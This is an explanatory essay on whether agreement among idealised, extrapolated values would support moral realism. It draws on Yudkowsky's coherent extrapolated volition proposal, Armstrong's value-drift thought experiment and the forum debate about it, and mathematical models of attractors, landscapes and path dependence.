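# Would the convergence of extrapolated values support moral realism?

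## What does it mean for extrapolated values to converge?

Extrapolating someone's values means working out what they would value after learning more, reasoning better and reflecting longer. Extrapolated values converge if people who start with different values would all end up with the same ones. Philosophers have long argued about whether such convergence would support moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Some take it as a sign that morality is objective, and others think it would show only how reflection affects people. The question also comes up in work on artificial intelligence, because in 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's extrapolated wishes where they converge.

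Vera believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that their suffering is good even if it deters and comforts nobody. Tom believes that suffering is bad no matter who undergoes it, so punishment is at best a regrettable means to safety. Suppose both could think for ten thousand years, knowing every relevant fact and arguing with patient opponents. At the end, Vera agrees with Tom, and neither changes their mind again, however long they continue.

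Their agreement may mean that Tom was right about morality all along. But perhaps long reflection wears down anger in human beings, whether or not anger is ever warranted, or perhaps Vera and Tom were never that far apart, having grown up among the same sort of people. We can't tell from the story, partly because it leaves out most of the details that matter: whether other people would have reached the same view, whether Vera would have reached it again if the process were repeated, and whether the two now want the same things or merely assent to the same sentence.

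### Realism and its rivals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) notes that "Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise" looks like the same sort of claim as "Nyx is a black cat". Moral realists take that appearance at face value. They think that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of them are true. Many philosophers add that the facts must be independent of us, and this is the part that matters for the debate about convergence.

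The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses a diamond to illustrate independence. The diamond is made of carbon, whatever people believe about it. Its value, say $1,000, does depend on what people think, and would rise if everybody thought the diamond was worth more. For a moral realist, the wrongness of cruelty is like the diamond's composition, in that cruelty would be wrong even if everybody believed otherwise.

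Note that "everybody would be wrong" is ambiguous. Everybody as they are today might be wrong about whether criminals deserve to suffer, while nobody could still be wrong about it after perfect reflection. Philosophers mark the difference with the figure of an ideal reasoner, an imagined agent with full relevant information and no faults of reasoning. Robust realism is the form of moral realism on which moral facts would hold even if every ideal reasoner missed them. (Some writers use "robust" more loosely, for any realism that makes moral facts objective.)

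Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, or at least fit into the world that science describes. A utilitarian who identifies moral obligation with producing happiness is one example. G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that, whatever natural property one picks, it still makes sense to ask whether the things that have it are good, whereas it makes no sense to ask whether a triangle has three sides. Naturalists reply that someone who understands the word "water" can sensibly wonder whether water is H2O, even though it is. Non-naturalists agree with Moore, but they must then explain how moral facts relate to natural ones and how anybody finds out about them. A naturalist can also be a robust realist, because if wrongness just is a matter of lost happiness, that could presumably remain true even if the ideal reasoners never noticed it.

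Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no such independent moral truths, and people hold it for different reasons. Noncognitivists think that moral judgements don't aim at truth. For A. J. Ayer, "Stealing money is wrong" amounted to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think that moral judgements do aim at truth but are never true, which is roughly what an atheist thinks about claims that God loves us. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on us in roughly the way the diamond's price does.

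Constructivism is the rival to realism most closely related to convergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes constructivists as holding that any truths about what people ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under suitable conditions of choice, rather than on independent normative facts. Philosophers disagree about how to classify this view. John Rawls, who brought the term into moral theory in 1980, meant it as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism. Some self-described realists regard certain versions as a defence of their position, while others object that making moral facts depend on us changes the subject. Constructivism counts as anti-realist on the definition of realism above, because it makes moral truth depend on what someone would think, even if that person is idealised.

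Relativism, the view that a moral claim can be true for one person or group and false for another, is harder to classify. Many people treat it as the opposite of realism, and *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines "objective" in a way that rules it out. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone could be both a relativist and a realist if they believed that different duties bind different castes and that this is an objective fact about the universe. If relativism is true, Vera and Tom's final agreement might consist of two truths, one for each of them, that happen to have the same content.

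### Extrapolation, equilibrium and CEV

The simplest extrapolation corrects a factual mistake. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) uses the example throughout of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would give him what he asked for but not what he wanted. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B.

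Fred's plan to kill Steve is a harder case. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow into someone who hates nobody. If that hope came true, he would look back on the plan with horror. So Yudkowsky does not count killing Steve as part of what Fred wants in the extrapolated sense. The extrapolation reaches this result by changing Fred himself in a direction he already wishes to go, rather than by supplying a missing fact about Steve.

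Extrapolation becomes contentious here because somebody has to decide which changes are improvements. Vera may regard her anger at wrongdoers as one of her better traits. If an extrapolation began by removing that anger, the resulting person would agree with Tom, but it is much less clear that this person speaks for Vera than that the Fred who knows about box B speaks for Fred.

Yudkowsky offered some rough measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability. For example, there might be only a 30% chance that Fred would want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it and would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance the person would readily agree, at medium distance they would agree only after long education and argument, and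 at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible, as Vera might if she were shown the values she would have after ten thousand years.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is this idea applied to humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should first work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had done more of our growing up together. The AI would then act only where the results cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Coherence depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a firm, clear one of 10%. Blocking an outcome also takes less agreement than bringing one about. Yudkowsky was still developing the proposal, and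 by the end of the same essay he had made some of these rules optional. If humanity's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was meant to fail visibly and do no harm.

CEV does not require everyone to reach the same values, and it was not an argument for moral realism. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying moral theory for everyone to find, and he wrote that "A CEV has no moral authority". That remark is in tension with his proposal to take the reply he would give under idealized conditions and "call it the right answer", which sounds much like a theory of what makes answers right.

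Rawls's term "reflective equilibrium" is an older name for a point where moral reflection might end. Someone reaches it by adjusting their particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit. Suppose Vera holds the principle that violent people deserve to suffer, then hears of a man whose brain tumour made him violent. She judges that he doesn't deserve to suffer. She can restrict her principle to people who are responsible for what they do, or keep the principle and give up the judgement. Either way, she has more cases to consider.

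In the narrow version of reflective equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person would do little more than tidy up the opinions she started with. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant psychology or other background theory, and she may end up with a completely different outlook. The pure form of wide reflective equilibrium takes in every relevant argument, and Rawls doubted that anyone could reach it.

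An endpoint is a set of values that further extrapolation leaves unchanged, which is a stricter condition than equilibrium. Vera's judgements and principles might fit together perfectly until a new argument upset them. She would then have reached an equilibrium but not an endpoint. Rawls allowed that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of their reflection may affect which principles they reach. The method of reflective equilibrium is itself neutral about moral realism. Rawls called it "a kind of psychology" and did not assume that objective moral truths lay behind it, while David Brink and some other philosophers combine it with realism and treat its results as evidence of moral truth.

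### Whose values, and how reliably?

Convergence, in the plainest sense, means that different starting points lead to the same endpoint. It matters a great deal which starting points one has in mind.

Convergence can be in question even for one person. Suppose Vera could run her ten thousand years again and meet the arguments in a different order, with the brain tumour case in the last century instead of the first. If she then ended up a convinced retributivist, her agreement with Tom in the original run would be an accident of the order in which she met the arguments. Yudkowsky expected something similar of Fred. He thought that if several versions of Fred were educated for years and each was asked to write the code for an AI, they would probably write different AIs. His formula for CEV therefore includes a condition about paths as well as one about people. Where humanity's future course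 depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open.

The method of extrapolation can vary as well. Yudkowsky thought that different reasonable definitions of "what we would want" might settle into different self-consistent results, or might all lead to essentially the same one, and he was fairly relaxed about which, provided that the result was a good world to live in. (Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has described a less comfortable scenario in which reflection takes very many starting points to very few endpoints, so that the process may have fixed the result.)

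Most discussions of convergence are about human beings in general. People already agree on a lot, but this may be only because they have done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-run future is likely to be, compares them to two walkers. If the walkers start from the same spot and each go 10 metres in any direction, they will still be close together, but that gives little reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles.

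Some philosophers require convergence among all possible agents, however different their initial desires and moral education. The main example is Michael Smith, whose *The Moral Problem* (1994) ties the existence of reasons for action to what all fully rational creatures would want. Sobel (1999) points out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that agreement among actual humans would not be enough for Smith, since otherwise it would be "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters".

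Sobel's remark about dissenters shows why it matters whether agreement comes about by luck. If a plague killed everyone with Vera's temperament, the survivors would all agree, but they would be no wiser. Agreement might also come from something all humans share, such as a set of inherited emotions. That agreement wouldn't be luck, and it would hold reliably among humans, but it would give no reason to expect a mind with a different history to agree. Agreement would be independent of who was reflecting only if every possible ideal reasoner had to reach the same values.

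One could also make convergence necessary by definition, by refusing to count anyone as having reflected properly until they reach the approved conclusion. Vera's change of mind would then be guaranteed, and worthless as a finding. Smith avoids this. He largely takes over an account of deliberation from Bernard Williams, on which a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Smith adds that the agent must be free of depression and similar conditions and must care whether their desires form a coherent and justified whole. None of these requirements specifies what the agent ends up wanting. Sobel stresses this because it makes Smith's prediction of agreement interesting and allows the prediction to be false.

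### Agreement in what?

Vera and Tom might come to agree in their beliefs about value but still want different things. Sobel describes a weak kind of convergence in which all fully rational agents agree about what each person has reason to do in each situation. They might agree that Vera has reason to climb mountains because she would still love climbing after full reflection, and that Tom has none because he wouldn't. Vera and Tom can accept all the same claims while their desires differ to any degree. Smith needs a stronger kind of convergence, in which the desires themselves converge.

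Beliefs and desires can also conflict within one person. Vera might conclude that nobody deserves to suffer and still be glad to see people suffer. This is one reason Forethought set separate conditions for the convergence they hope for: it should be widespread, it should be accurate, and people should be motivated to act on it. Agreement alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. The motivation they have in mind is a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor and believes that this is best lacks that motivation if they would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better.

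But a shared desire for the best is not much of an agreement by itself. Vera and Tom may both have had it at the beginning, when they disagreed completely about punishment. Sobel calls this kind of agreement thin. Agreement is thicker when it specifies more of what people want, so two people who both want to hear *Exile on Main Street* at full volume agree more thickly than two who both want to hear some music. Some thin agreement probably exists among all rational agents, who may all want to avoid mistakes or live a good life. Thick agreement among all of them would be very surprising, and Sobel allows that it might bring moral agreement with it. He also warns that unless defenders of convergence say in advance how thick the agreement must be, they can cheat by answering every apparent disagreement with something vaguer on which the parties do agree.

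People can also agree on a fairly specific conclusion for unrelated reasons. In his later work, Rawls hoped that followers of different religions and philosophies could endorse the same liberal political principles, each for their own reasons. If Vera gave up retribution because she came to think that vengeance belongs to God, and Tom rejected it because he thought pain was bad, they would vote the same way on prisons but disagree about nearly all the underlying moral questions.

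Two people's desires can match in two ways. Suppose Tom and someone else both want Tom to have the larger slice of cake. They want the same state of the world, but only Tom wants the larger slice for himself. If instead each wants the larger slice for themselves, they want different states of the world, but their desires have the same *de se* content, meaning content about oneself. Smith has this second kind of match in mind. In Sobel's simplest example, every fully rational agent wants only their own pleasure. These agents' desires converge in Smith's sense, but this is compatible with a great deal of conflict between them.

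Nobody expects ten thousand years of reflection to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith argues that values can still converge, because he treats a person's tastes as part of their circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a bar with very good wine would give him a reason to go there. People with opposite tastes can thus agree on what to want for themselves given either taste.

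This works for beer but not for everything, and Sobel explains why with a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He opposes cruelty unconditionally, so he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. His dislike of spinach is a taste and his opposition to cruelty is an ideal. Vera's original view about punishment was plainly an ideal, because she did not think wrongdoers would no longer deserve to suffer if she stopped wanting them to.

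Agents could reach full agreement by treating all their preferences as tastes. Each would then want, for any situation, to satisfy whatever preferences they had in that situation, including cruel ones. Because this agreement would have almost no moral content, Sobel assumes that Smith must mean something else. On the remaining interpretation, fully rational agents would sort their preferences into tastes and ideals in the same way and would also share the same ideals.

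Sobel thinks full convergence in desire would require more than moral agreement. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring how they look, but don't think that anyone who lacks this ideal is immoral or irrational. Gibbard calls such ideals existential, because they are choices about what kind of person to be. Full convergence would have to eliminate these ideals or make everyone share them. Sobel notes that Smith could instead predict agreement only about right and wrong. This smaller prediction seems to be the relevant one for moral realism, since continued disagreement about how to dress would hardly count against the objectivity of morals.

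### Two claims about what convergence would show

Suppose, then, that the agreement is as strong as anyone could ask. All ideal reasoners, from every possible starting point, come to share Tom's view of punishment, in thick detail, as an ideal, and they want to act on it. Someone can still ask which way the explanation runs. An election makes a person president. A blood test, however good, does not make a person ill, and a good test comes out positive because the illness is already there. Christine Korsgaard draws a contrast of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports in its account of constructivism. On what she calls procedural realism, moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them. On substantive realism, the procedures are correct because they track moral truths that exist without them. (Only the substantive kind is realism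 on the definition used above.)

The constitutive claim is that moral truth consists in what ideal reasoners would converge on. The evidential claim is that convergence is evidence of moral facts that exist independently of it. Robust realists have to reject the constitutive claim, because they think moral facts could hold even if every ideal reasoner missed them. They can still accept the evidential claim. Someone could also reject both claims and treat the agreement as a fact about reflection and the minds that engage in it.

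## Do few endpoints show that the process, not the starting values, fixed the result?

One reason to distrust agreement among extrapolated values is that the extrapolation itself may have produced it. Armstrong (2013) illustrated this worry in *Mahatma Armstrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by imagining what might happen if he kept turning into the person he wanted to be.

Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more. Armstrong 2 has achieved this and wants to go further, so he makes himself a perfect utilitarian towards humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 wonders why humans should count for more than animals, and extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 worries that nobody has a clear definition of sentience, so he includes all living things. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life unclear too, because of viruses,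 and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 wonders whether there is art in everything, and comes to value everything. Armstrong 7 is in turmoil because animals keep eating each other and destroying valuable rocks. He decides that morality requires him to try to wipe out every living thing and keep whatever is left in a permanently unchanging state.

Armstrong thinks this drift is possible but not inevitable, and he mentions other possible endpoints, such as complete indifference. He concludes that his initial values should dominate when there is a large conflict. He isn't persuaded by the fact that Armstrong 7's values grew out of his own, since torturers could probably make him accept any values. An imaginary opponent objects that this case is different because Armstrong 7 is at the end of the path that Armstrong 1 would want to follow. Armstrong replies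 that now that he knows where the path ends, he must make sure to change it.

That reply is a weaker objection to extrapolation than it seems. Where a line of thought leads is a relevant fact, so an extrapolation that gave Armstrong 1 every relevant fact would include it. He might then refuse the first step, in which case Armstrong 7 would never exist.

Commenters on Armstrong's post disagreed about where the sequence goes wrong. Yudkowsky imagined showing it to a young AI as an example of what not to do, and the AI asking which transition is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. Manfred blamed the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague a wish to preserve anyone's values. lukstafi blamed the last step, because the earlier ones seem to have reasons behind them.

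If the initial values dominated, nobody would have to find the bad step, but good steps would be blocked too. Lukas_Gloor compared the post's argument to that of an 18th-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. Another commenter, nigerweiss, considered an AI that never gives people values they now find objectionable. Such an AI would be safe in a sense, but a committed racist would stay racist forever.

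### The dispute about attractors

In the comments, Armstrong generalized his story into a claim about attractors. An attractor is an endpoint, or a repeating cycle of states, that many starting points lead to, and its basin is the set of those starting points. Armstrong wrote that if extrapolation has few attractors, the process determines the outcome more than the initial values do.

Armstrong's own story fits the claim. Armstrongs 3 to 6 all notice that the line around the things that matter is unclear or arbitrary, and push it outwards. Somebody who began by caring only about their family, or only about mammals, would presumably end up in the same place.

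A commenter called cousin_it replied, "Or maybe it means that objective morality exists", with a smiley. Armstrong answered that if there were ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand attractors, moral realism would certainly be wrong, but the process would clearly be flawed.

About a year later, gjm asked why. Most optimisation processes have at most a discrete set of acceptable endpoints, meaning separate points with gaps between them, even when they can start from infinitely many places. Why would it be a flaw in CEV if the same were true there? Some years after that, TheWakalix suggested that what bothered Armstrong was the existence of several attractors. (Larks wondered whether morality might be disjunctive, with more than one acceptable answer.)

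TheWakalix's reading makes sense of Armstrong's second comment but puts it in conflict with his first. If the problem is that the starting values have too little influence on the result, a thousand attractors are better than one, and ten trillion would be better still. But one attractor is ideal if the problem is that reflection doesn't settle on a single answer. Every process would have at least one of these problems, unless everybody started with the same values. A thousand attractors also wouldn't make moral realism "certainly" wrong, because a robust realist could hold that at least 999 of them are mistaken.

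### One endpoint, imposed or worked out

A simple mathematical example shows how widely gjm's objection applies. Let a single number, x, stand for a person's values, and let each round of reflection replace x with c + k(x − c), where k lies between −1 and 1. Each round multiplies x − c by k, so the distance between x and c shrinks towards zero. Mathematicians call this kind of rule a contraction. With c = 10 and k = ½, somebody who starts at 0 moves to 5, then to 7.5, and somebody who starts at 100 moves to 55, then to 32.5. After ten rounds, the first is at 9.99 and the second is at 10.09.

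Armstrong's diagnosis is right for the contraction. In the long run the starting values make no difference, and people converge on 10 only because whoever wrote the rule chose c = 10. With c = 20, they would have converged on 20.

By contrast, the Babylonian method finds the square root of 2 by starting with any positive number x and repeatedly replacing it with the average of x and 2/x. If x is too big, then 2/x is too small, and their average is closer to the root. Starting from 1 gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. Starting from 100 gives 50.01, then 25.02, and reaches 1.4142136 after ten rounds.

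The starting guess doesn't affect the Babylonian method's final result either, but nobody chose that result, which is the square root of 2, about 1.4142136. Repeatedly halving the interval from 1 to 2, squaring the midpoint each time to see which half must contain the root, gives the same number. Whoever wrote the contraction chose its endpoint, whereas the Babylonian method calculates the answer to a question. Someone who saw only the starting and final values would find perfect convergence in both cases and could not tell them apart.

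### Two endpoints, and what makes one of them better

Optimisation can also end in more than one place. Imagine a landscape whose height at each point x is (x² − 1)², and walkers who always take small steps downhill. The landscape has two equally low points, at −1 and 1, with a hump between them at 0. Walkers who start to the left of the hump end at −1, and those who start to the right end at 1. (A walker who starts exactly at 0 stays there.) Infinitely many starting points lead to two attractors, and a walker's endpoint shows only which side of the hump they started on. The process has not failed, because walkers from either side reach the lowest possible height.

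Adding x/10 to the landscape's height tilts it slightly. The low point on the left moves to about −1.01, with a height of about −0.10, and the one on the right moves to about 0.99, with a height of about 0.10. Someone who starts at 2 and walks downhill will stop at 0.99, even though the low point on the other side of the hump is lower. Here it does make sense to call the result a failure, because the walker was looking for low ground and the height of the landscape determines which of the two points is better.

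When gjm writes of "acceptable endpoints", he assumes that something in extrapolation plays the part of height. The person's initial values are one candidate, and Armstrong in effect chooses them when he lets his initial values overrule Armstrong 7. But Lukas_Gloor objected that Armstrong 1 should have no say in the result until he has gone through all the arguments, since his own values might imply conclusions that he would find even more absurd.

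The values at the endpoint are no better as a standard. Further reflection wouldn't change them, so the people who hold them will normally approve of them. This may be true at every endpoint, even if there are a thousand.

Independent moral facts would determine how the endpoints rank, whatever anyone thought, just as height determines which of the two low points is lower. But cousin_it suggested that few endpoints might be a sign of such facts, and an argument for that suggestion can't assume that the facts exist.

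It's also possible that nothing in extrapolation corresponds to height. A person might have habits of changing their mind, such as dropping distinctions they can't defend, that serve no goal. Extrapolation would then be more like the contraction than like a search for low ground. gjm's narrow point would still hold, because the contraction also has fewer endpoints than starting points. But the comparison with optimisation would no longer give any reason to call the endpoints satisfactory.

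### How few is few?

A thousand attractors for ten trillion starting points is one for every ten billion. Whether that is few depends on how many we would otherwise have expected.

One possible comparison is with reflection that has no direction. In this model, there are ten trillion possible sets of values, and each is assigned a next set, picked at random from the whole list. Anyone who holds a set of values moves to the one assigned to it, then to the one assigned to that, and so on. Mathematicians call this a random map. According to Romero and Zertuche, in *The Asymptotic Number of Attractors in the Random Map Model*, a random map on n states has on average about ½(ln 2n + 0.577) attractors, a formula they credit to Kruskal. For ten trillion states, this comes to 15.6. They also found that the variance is roughly equal to the average, so most such maps would have between about 12 and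 20 attractors.

The number is so small because paths merge. A path through a random map of this size typically runs for a few million steps before it returns to a state it has already visited. A second path also passes through millions of states, and if it lands on any state in the first path, it follows that path from then on. Most of the attractors are repeating cycles. On average, only one is an endpoint in the strict sense, meaning a state that leads to itself, because each of the ten trillion states has a one in ten trillion chance of doing so.

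The basins are also very unequal. Mutafchiev and Finch (2025), in *Large Components and Trees of Random Mappings*, report that the largest basin contains 75.8% of all states on average, a figure that Flajolet and Odlyzko first derived in *Random mapping statistics* (1990). *Joint Probabilities within Random Permutations* (2022) puts the chance that a single basin contains more than half of the states at ln(1 + √2), or about 88%. Two starting points chosen at random lead to the same attractor two times in three. So if Vera and Tom's ten thousand years of reflection had consisted of random jumps, they would still probably have ended up in the same attractor, and their agreement would show no moral insight.

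By this comparison, a thousand attractors is a lot, more than sixty times the average for a random map. Evolutionary biology offers a very different comparison. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, studied organisms that improve by small mutations until no further small mutation helps. Their mathematics applies equally well to someone with opinions on 43 yes/no moral questions.

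There are 2⁴³ possible sets of answers to 43 such questions, about 8.8 trillion, which is close to Armstrong's ten trillion. Suppose each set has a random score, and the person changes one answer at a time, only when the change raises the score. They stop when their set scores higher than all 43 sets that differ from it by one answer. Their set and those 43 are equally likely to have the highest score, so any given set has a 1/44 chance of being a stopping place. That makes about 200 billion stopping places, and a thousand is very few by comparison.

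The number of endpoints depends heavily on how many answers the person can change at once. If they can also change two answers together, each set has to beat 946 others instead of 43, and the number of endpoints falls to about 9.3 billion. Kauffman and Levin note that the same calculation works for any number of simultaneous changes. With up to eleven, it gives about 1,045 endpoints, almost exactly the number in Armstrong's example. If the person can change all 43 answers at once, only the best set remains. The scores are the same in every case, so the number of endpoints here reflects how many answers the person can revise at once and doesn't show whether the scores measure anything real.

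Having many endpoints isn't obviously good, either. Kauffman and Levin estimate that even a climber who begins at the lowest score usually gets stuck after about log₂(n) steps, where n is the number of neighbours. For 43 questions, that is five or six steps. At least 37 of the original answers would then survive, but mainly because the person soon ran out of single changes that helped. Anyone who judged extrapolation only by how much of the starting point it preserved would have to prefer this person to someone who changed more answers and reached a higher score by the same standard.

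The number of endpoints also depends on how much the questions affect each other. Durrett and Limic (2003) point out in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* that if each trait contributes to the score separately, there is exactly one optimum. Similarly, if the best answer to each moral question, such as one about punishment, never depended on the answers to the others, a person could settle each question in turn, and the starting values wouldn't matter.

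Even a little interaction between traits can produce many optima. Durrett and Limic examined landscapes in which each trait's contribution also depends on one neighbouring trait. For one way of drawing the random contributions, they found that the expected number of optima grows by a factor of about 1.15 with each extra trait. At that rate, a landscape with 43 traits would have about 470 optima on average. The number also varies between landscapes, ranging from 128 to more than 32 million in a thousand simulated landscapes with 96 traits.

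The number of endpoints also doesn't measure how different they are. Durrett and Limic simulated a landscape with 256 traits and about 70 trillion local optima. Two random states would typically differ in about 128 traits, but the typical local optimum differed from the best one in only 40 to 75. If reflection worked like this, people could end up at any of trillions of endpoints and still be much closer to one another than when they started. Conversely, there could be only two endpoints that have nothing in common.

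Nobody knows which of these comparisons suits moral reflection. Moral reflection is presumably less erratic than a random map. A landscape of random scores isn't realistic either, since similar moral views probably have similar merits. Kauffman and Levin say much the same of genes, and treat the random case as a baseline. Without a better idea of what to expect, neither Armstrong nor cousin_it can conclude much from the number 1,000.

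### How much of the starting point survives

Information theory can make part of Armstrong's claim about the initial values exact. A bit is the answer to one yes/no question. It takes about 43 bits to pick out one of ten trillion starting points, and about 10 to pick out one of a thousand attractors. So learning only which attractor a person reached gives at most 10 bits about their original values, and no later analysis can recover the other 33.

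The process reaches the maximum of ten bits only if the basins are all about the same size. Krawitz and Shmulevich defined a measure that takes size into account in *Basin Entropy in Boolean Network Ensembles*. If b is the fraction of starting points in a basin, the basin entropy is the sum of −b log₂ b over all the basins. This is the average number of bits you learn about a randomly chosen starting point from knowing which attractor it reaches. Sixteen equal basins would have an entropy of 4 bits. A large random map also has about 16 attractors, but its entropy averages only about 0.9 bits because one basin is usually much bigger than the rest. By contrast, the climber who changes one answer at a time could preserve up to 37.5 of the original 43 bits.

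Krawitz and Shmulevich found that in Boolean networks, which are sets of on/off switches that control one another, basin entropy keeps growing with the size of the network only at the boundary between ordered and disordered behaviour. It levels off in both very ordered and very chaotic networks. *Random Boolean Networks* (2007) likewise gives a finite basin entropy for networks in which every switch depends on all the others. If reflection behaved at all like this, people could lose almost every trace of their original values either because a strict rule pulled them all in one direction or because they changed their minds wildly.

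But losing information about the start isn't always bad for the person. Once extrapolation has corrected Fred's mistake about which box holds the diamond, he believes the same as a second Fred who guessed the right box from the beginning. Both Freds should be pleased that this difference is gone, but they would have reason to complain if extrapolation also erased the difference between wanting a diamond and wanting a banana. The calculation doesn't show whether the 10 bits that survive are the ones a person cares about most or trivial ones.

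The process need not have supplied everything else, either. A full description of an endpoint might take thousands of pages, with only 10 bits depending on where the person started. The rest would come partly from the rules of the extrapolation, as the 10 in the contraction came from c, partly from facts the person learned about the world, and perhaps partly from moral facts, if there are any. Armstrong contrasts the process with the initial values, which groups all of these sources under the process. So the objection from optimisation does show that few endpoints alone don't prove a flaw. But few endpoints alone don't support cousin_it's view either, since contractions and random maps also have few endpoints without discovering anything.

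### Varying the process

A small set of endpoints shows that changing the starting values makes little difference to the outcome. To conclude that the process fixed the outcome, one also has to show that a different process would have produced a different outcome. This requires a second test that keeps the starting values the same and varies the process.

Changing c moves the endpoint of the contraction, while replacing the Babylonian method with repeated halving still gives the square root of 2. The test has to vary the part of the process that could be responsible for the endpoint. Changing k from ½ to ¼, for example, makes the contraction faster but leaves the endpoint at 10, so somebody who tried only that might wrongly conclude that 10 did not depend on the process.

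It can also be hard to say what counts as a different process. Replacing the 2 in the Babylonian method with a 3 changes the endpoint to the square root of 3. This doesn't discredit the method, because the new rule answers a different question. In arithmetic it's easy to tell a change of method from a change of question, but in ethics people may disagree about which has changed. If an extrapolation removes Vera's anger before working out what she values, she may say that this changes the question, while Tom may say that it only improves the method.

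Armstrong's story does badly on this test. bartimaeus, another commenter, thought that Armstrong 4 reasoned poorly, because the lack of a sharp line between sentient and non-sentient creatures doesn't mean that all living things are equally sentient. Armstrong 4 could have tried to work out how much each creature should count. Then the sequence would probably stop at the fourth step, and nobody would set out to destroy all life. The result depended on a rule that unclear boundaries must be eliminated, which Armstrong 1 never adopted and didn't need to adopt.

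The order of information is an obvious thing to vary in any extrapolation. One commenter, seed, suggested that hearing a hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about others, while hearing a hundred stories of people treating each other badly might make them care less. Since no human brain can hold all the facts, somebody has to choose which ones to present and when. People who knew about this effect might try to correct for it, and a useful test would be whether they still ended up with different values.

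The direction of adjustment could also vary. Larks described an extrapolation that changes people's ordinary desires to match their desires about what to desire, and contrasted it with reflective equilibrium, in which either kind of desire may change to fit the other. Larks expected reflective equilibrium to change people less, though it might also have few attractors.

Armstrong later listed several procedures of this kind on an AI safety podcast, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). One could extend people's basic values first and then fit these to people's preferences about their own preferences, or start with the latter. One could also rely heavily on human feedback, or idealise that feedback in ways people would approve of. Armstrong didn't know which would work best, and he didn't expect them all to lead to some true essence of human value, because he thinks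 there isn't one. His example was legal equality, which he regards as a successful extrapolation of people's rather confused feelings about fairness. If people discarded the idea and built something new from the same feelings, he said, the result might not be very close to what we have now.

Any endpoint would move under some change to the process. If torture can make Armstrong accept any values, then none of his conclusions is stable under every way of changing his mind, so the test has to exclude some methods. Excluding methods because they lead to unwelcome conclusions would be cheating. The people running the test should therefore decide which processes are acceptable before they know where each one ends, and give reasons that don't depend on the result.

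If the endpoint then stayed the same, the order of the arguments and the other features that had varied would no longer plausibly explain it. But the explanation might still be something that all the acceptable processes share, such as a demand for consistency or a dislike of arbitrary distinctions, or something that all the participants share. The number of endpoints can't settle whether independent moral facts would be a better explanation, which is a further question about evidence.

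## What would follow if reflection could end in several places?

Suppose every acceptable way of reflecting has more than one possible endpoint. Vera ends up agreeing with Tom that nobody deserves to suffer. Rosa, who knows just as much and reasons just as carefully, ends up certain that wrongdoers do deserve it, and another ten thousand years of reflection wouldn't change either woman's mind. One response is to conclude that there is no truth about what wrongdoers deserve. There are others, and which is most plausible depends partly on why Vera and Rosa ended up disagreeing.

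### Two people, or one person twice

Rosa may have started with different values. If she always cared more than Vera about people getting what they deserve, each may have reached the conclusion her own values led to. But Vera could also reach both conclusions herself if she reflected twice and met the arguments in a different order the second time. This is called path dependence, meaning that the endpoint depends on the route as well as the starting point.

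Marcello, a commenter on Yudkowsky's metaethics essays, raised path dependence as an objection to CEV. Someone's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they trust it, and the arguments they already trust affect how they judge later ones. Tiny differences could therefore grow into large ones, and Marcello saw no particular reason to expect a coherent result.

Giving everyone the same information might not make their values converge, because the order in which they receive it could matter. In the comments on Armstrong's post, the commenter seed described a hundred heartwarming stories and a hundred bitter ones. Suppose Vera hears all two hundred. If she hears the heartwarming ones first, she may regard the bad behaviour in the others as a sad exception. If she hears the bitter ones first, she might suspect the kind people of wanting something.

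In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or plain errors of logic, and an altruist learns that it would convince her too. If ideal reflection requires full information, she apparently has to read it. She might well call the book brainwashing before reading it, but would say afterwards that it had shown her a better way to live. She can't tell which description is correct just from knowing what the book would do to her.

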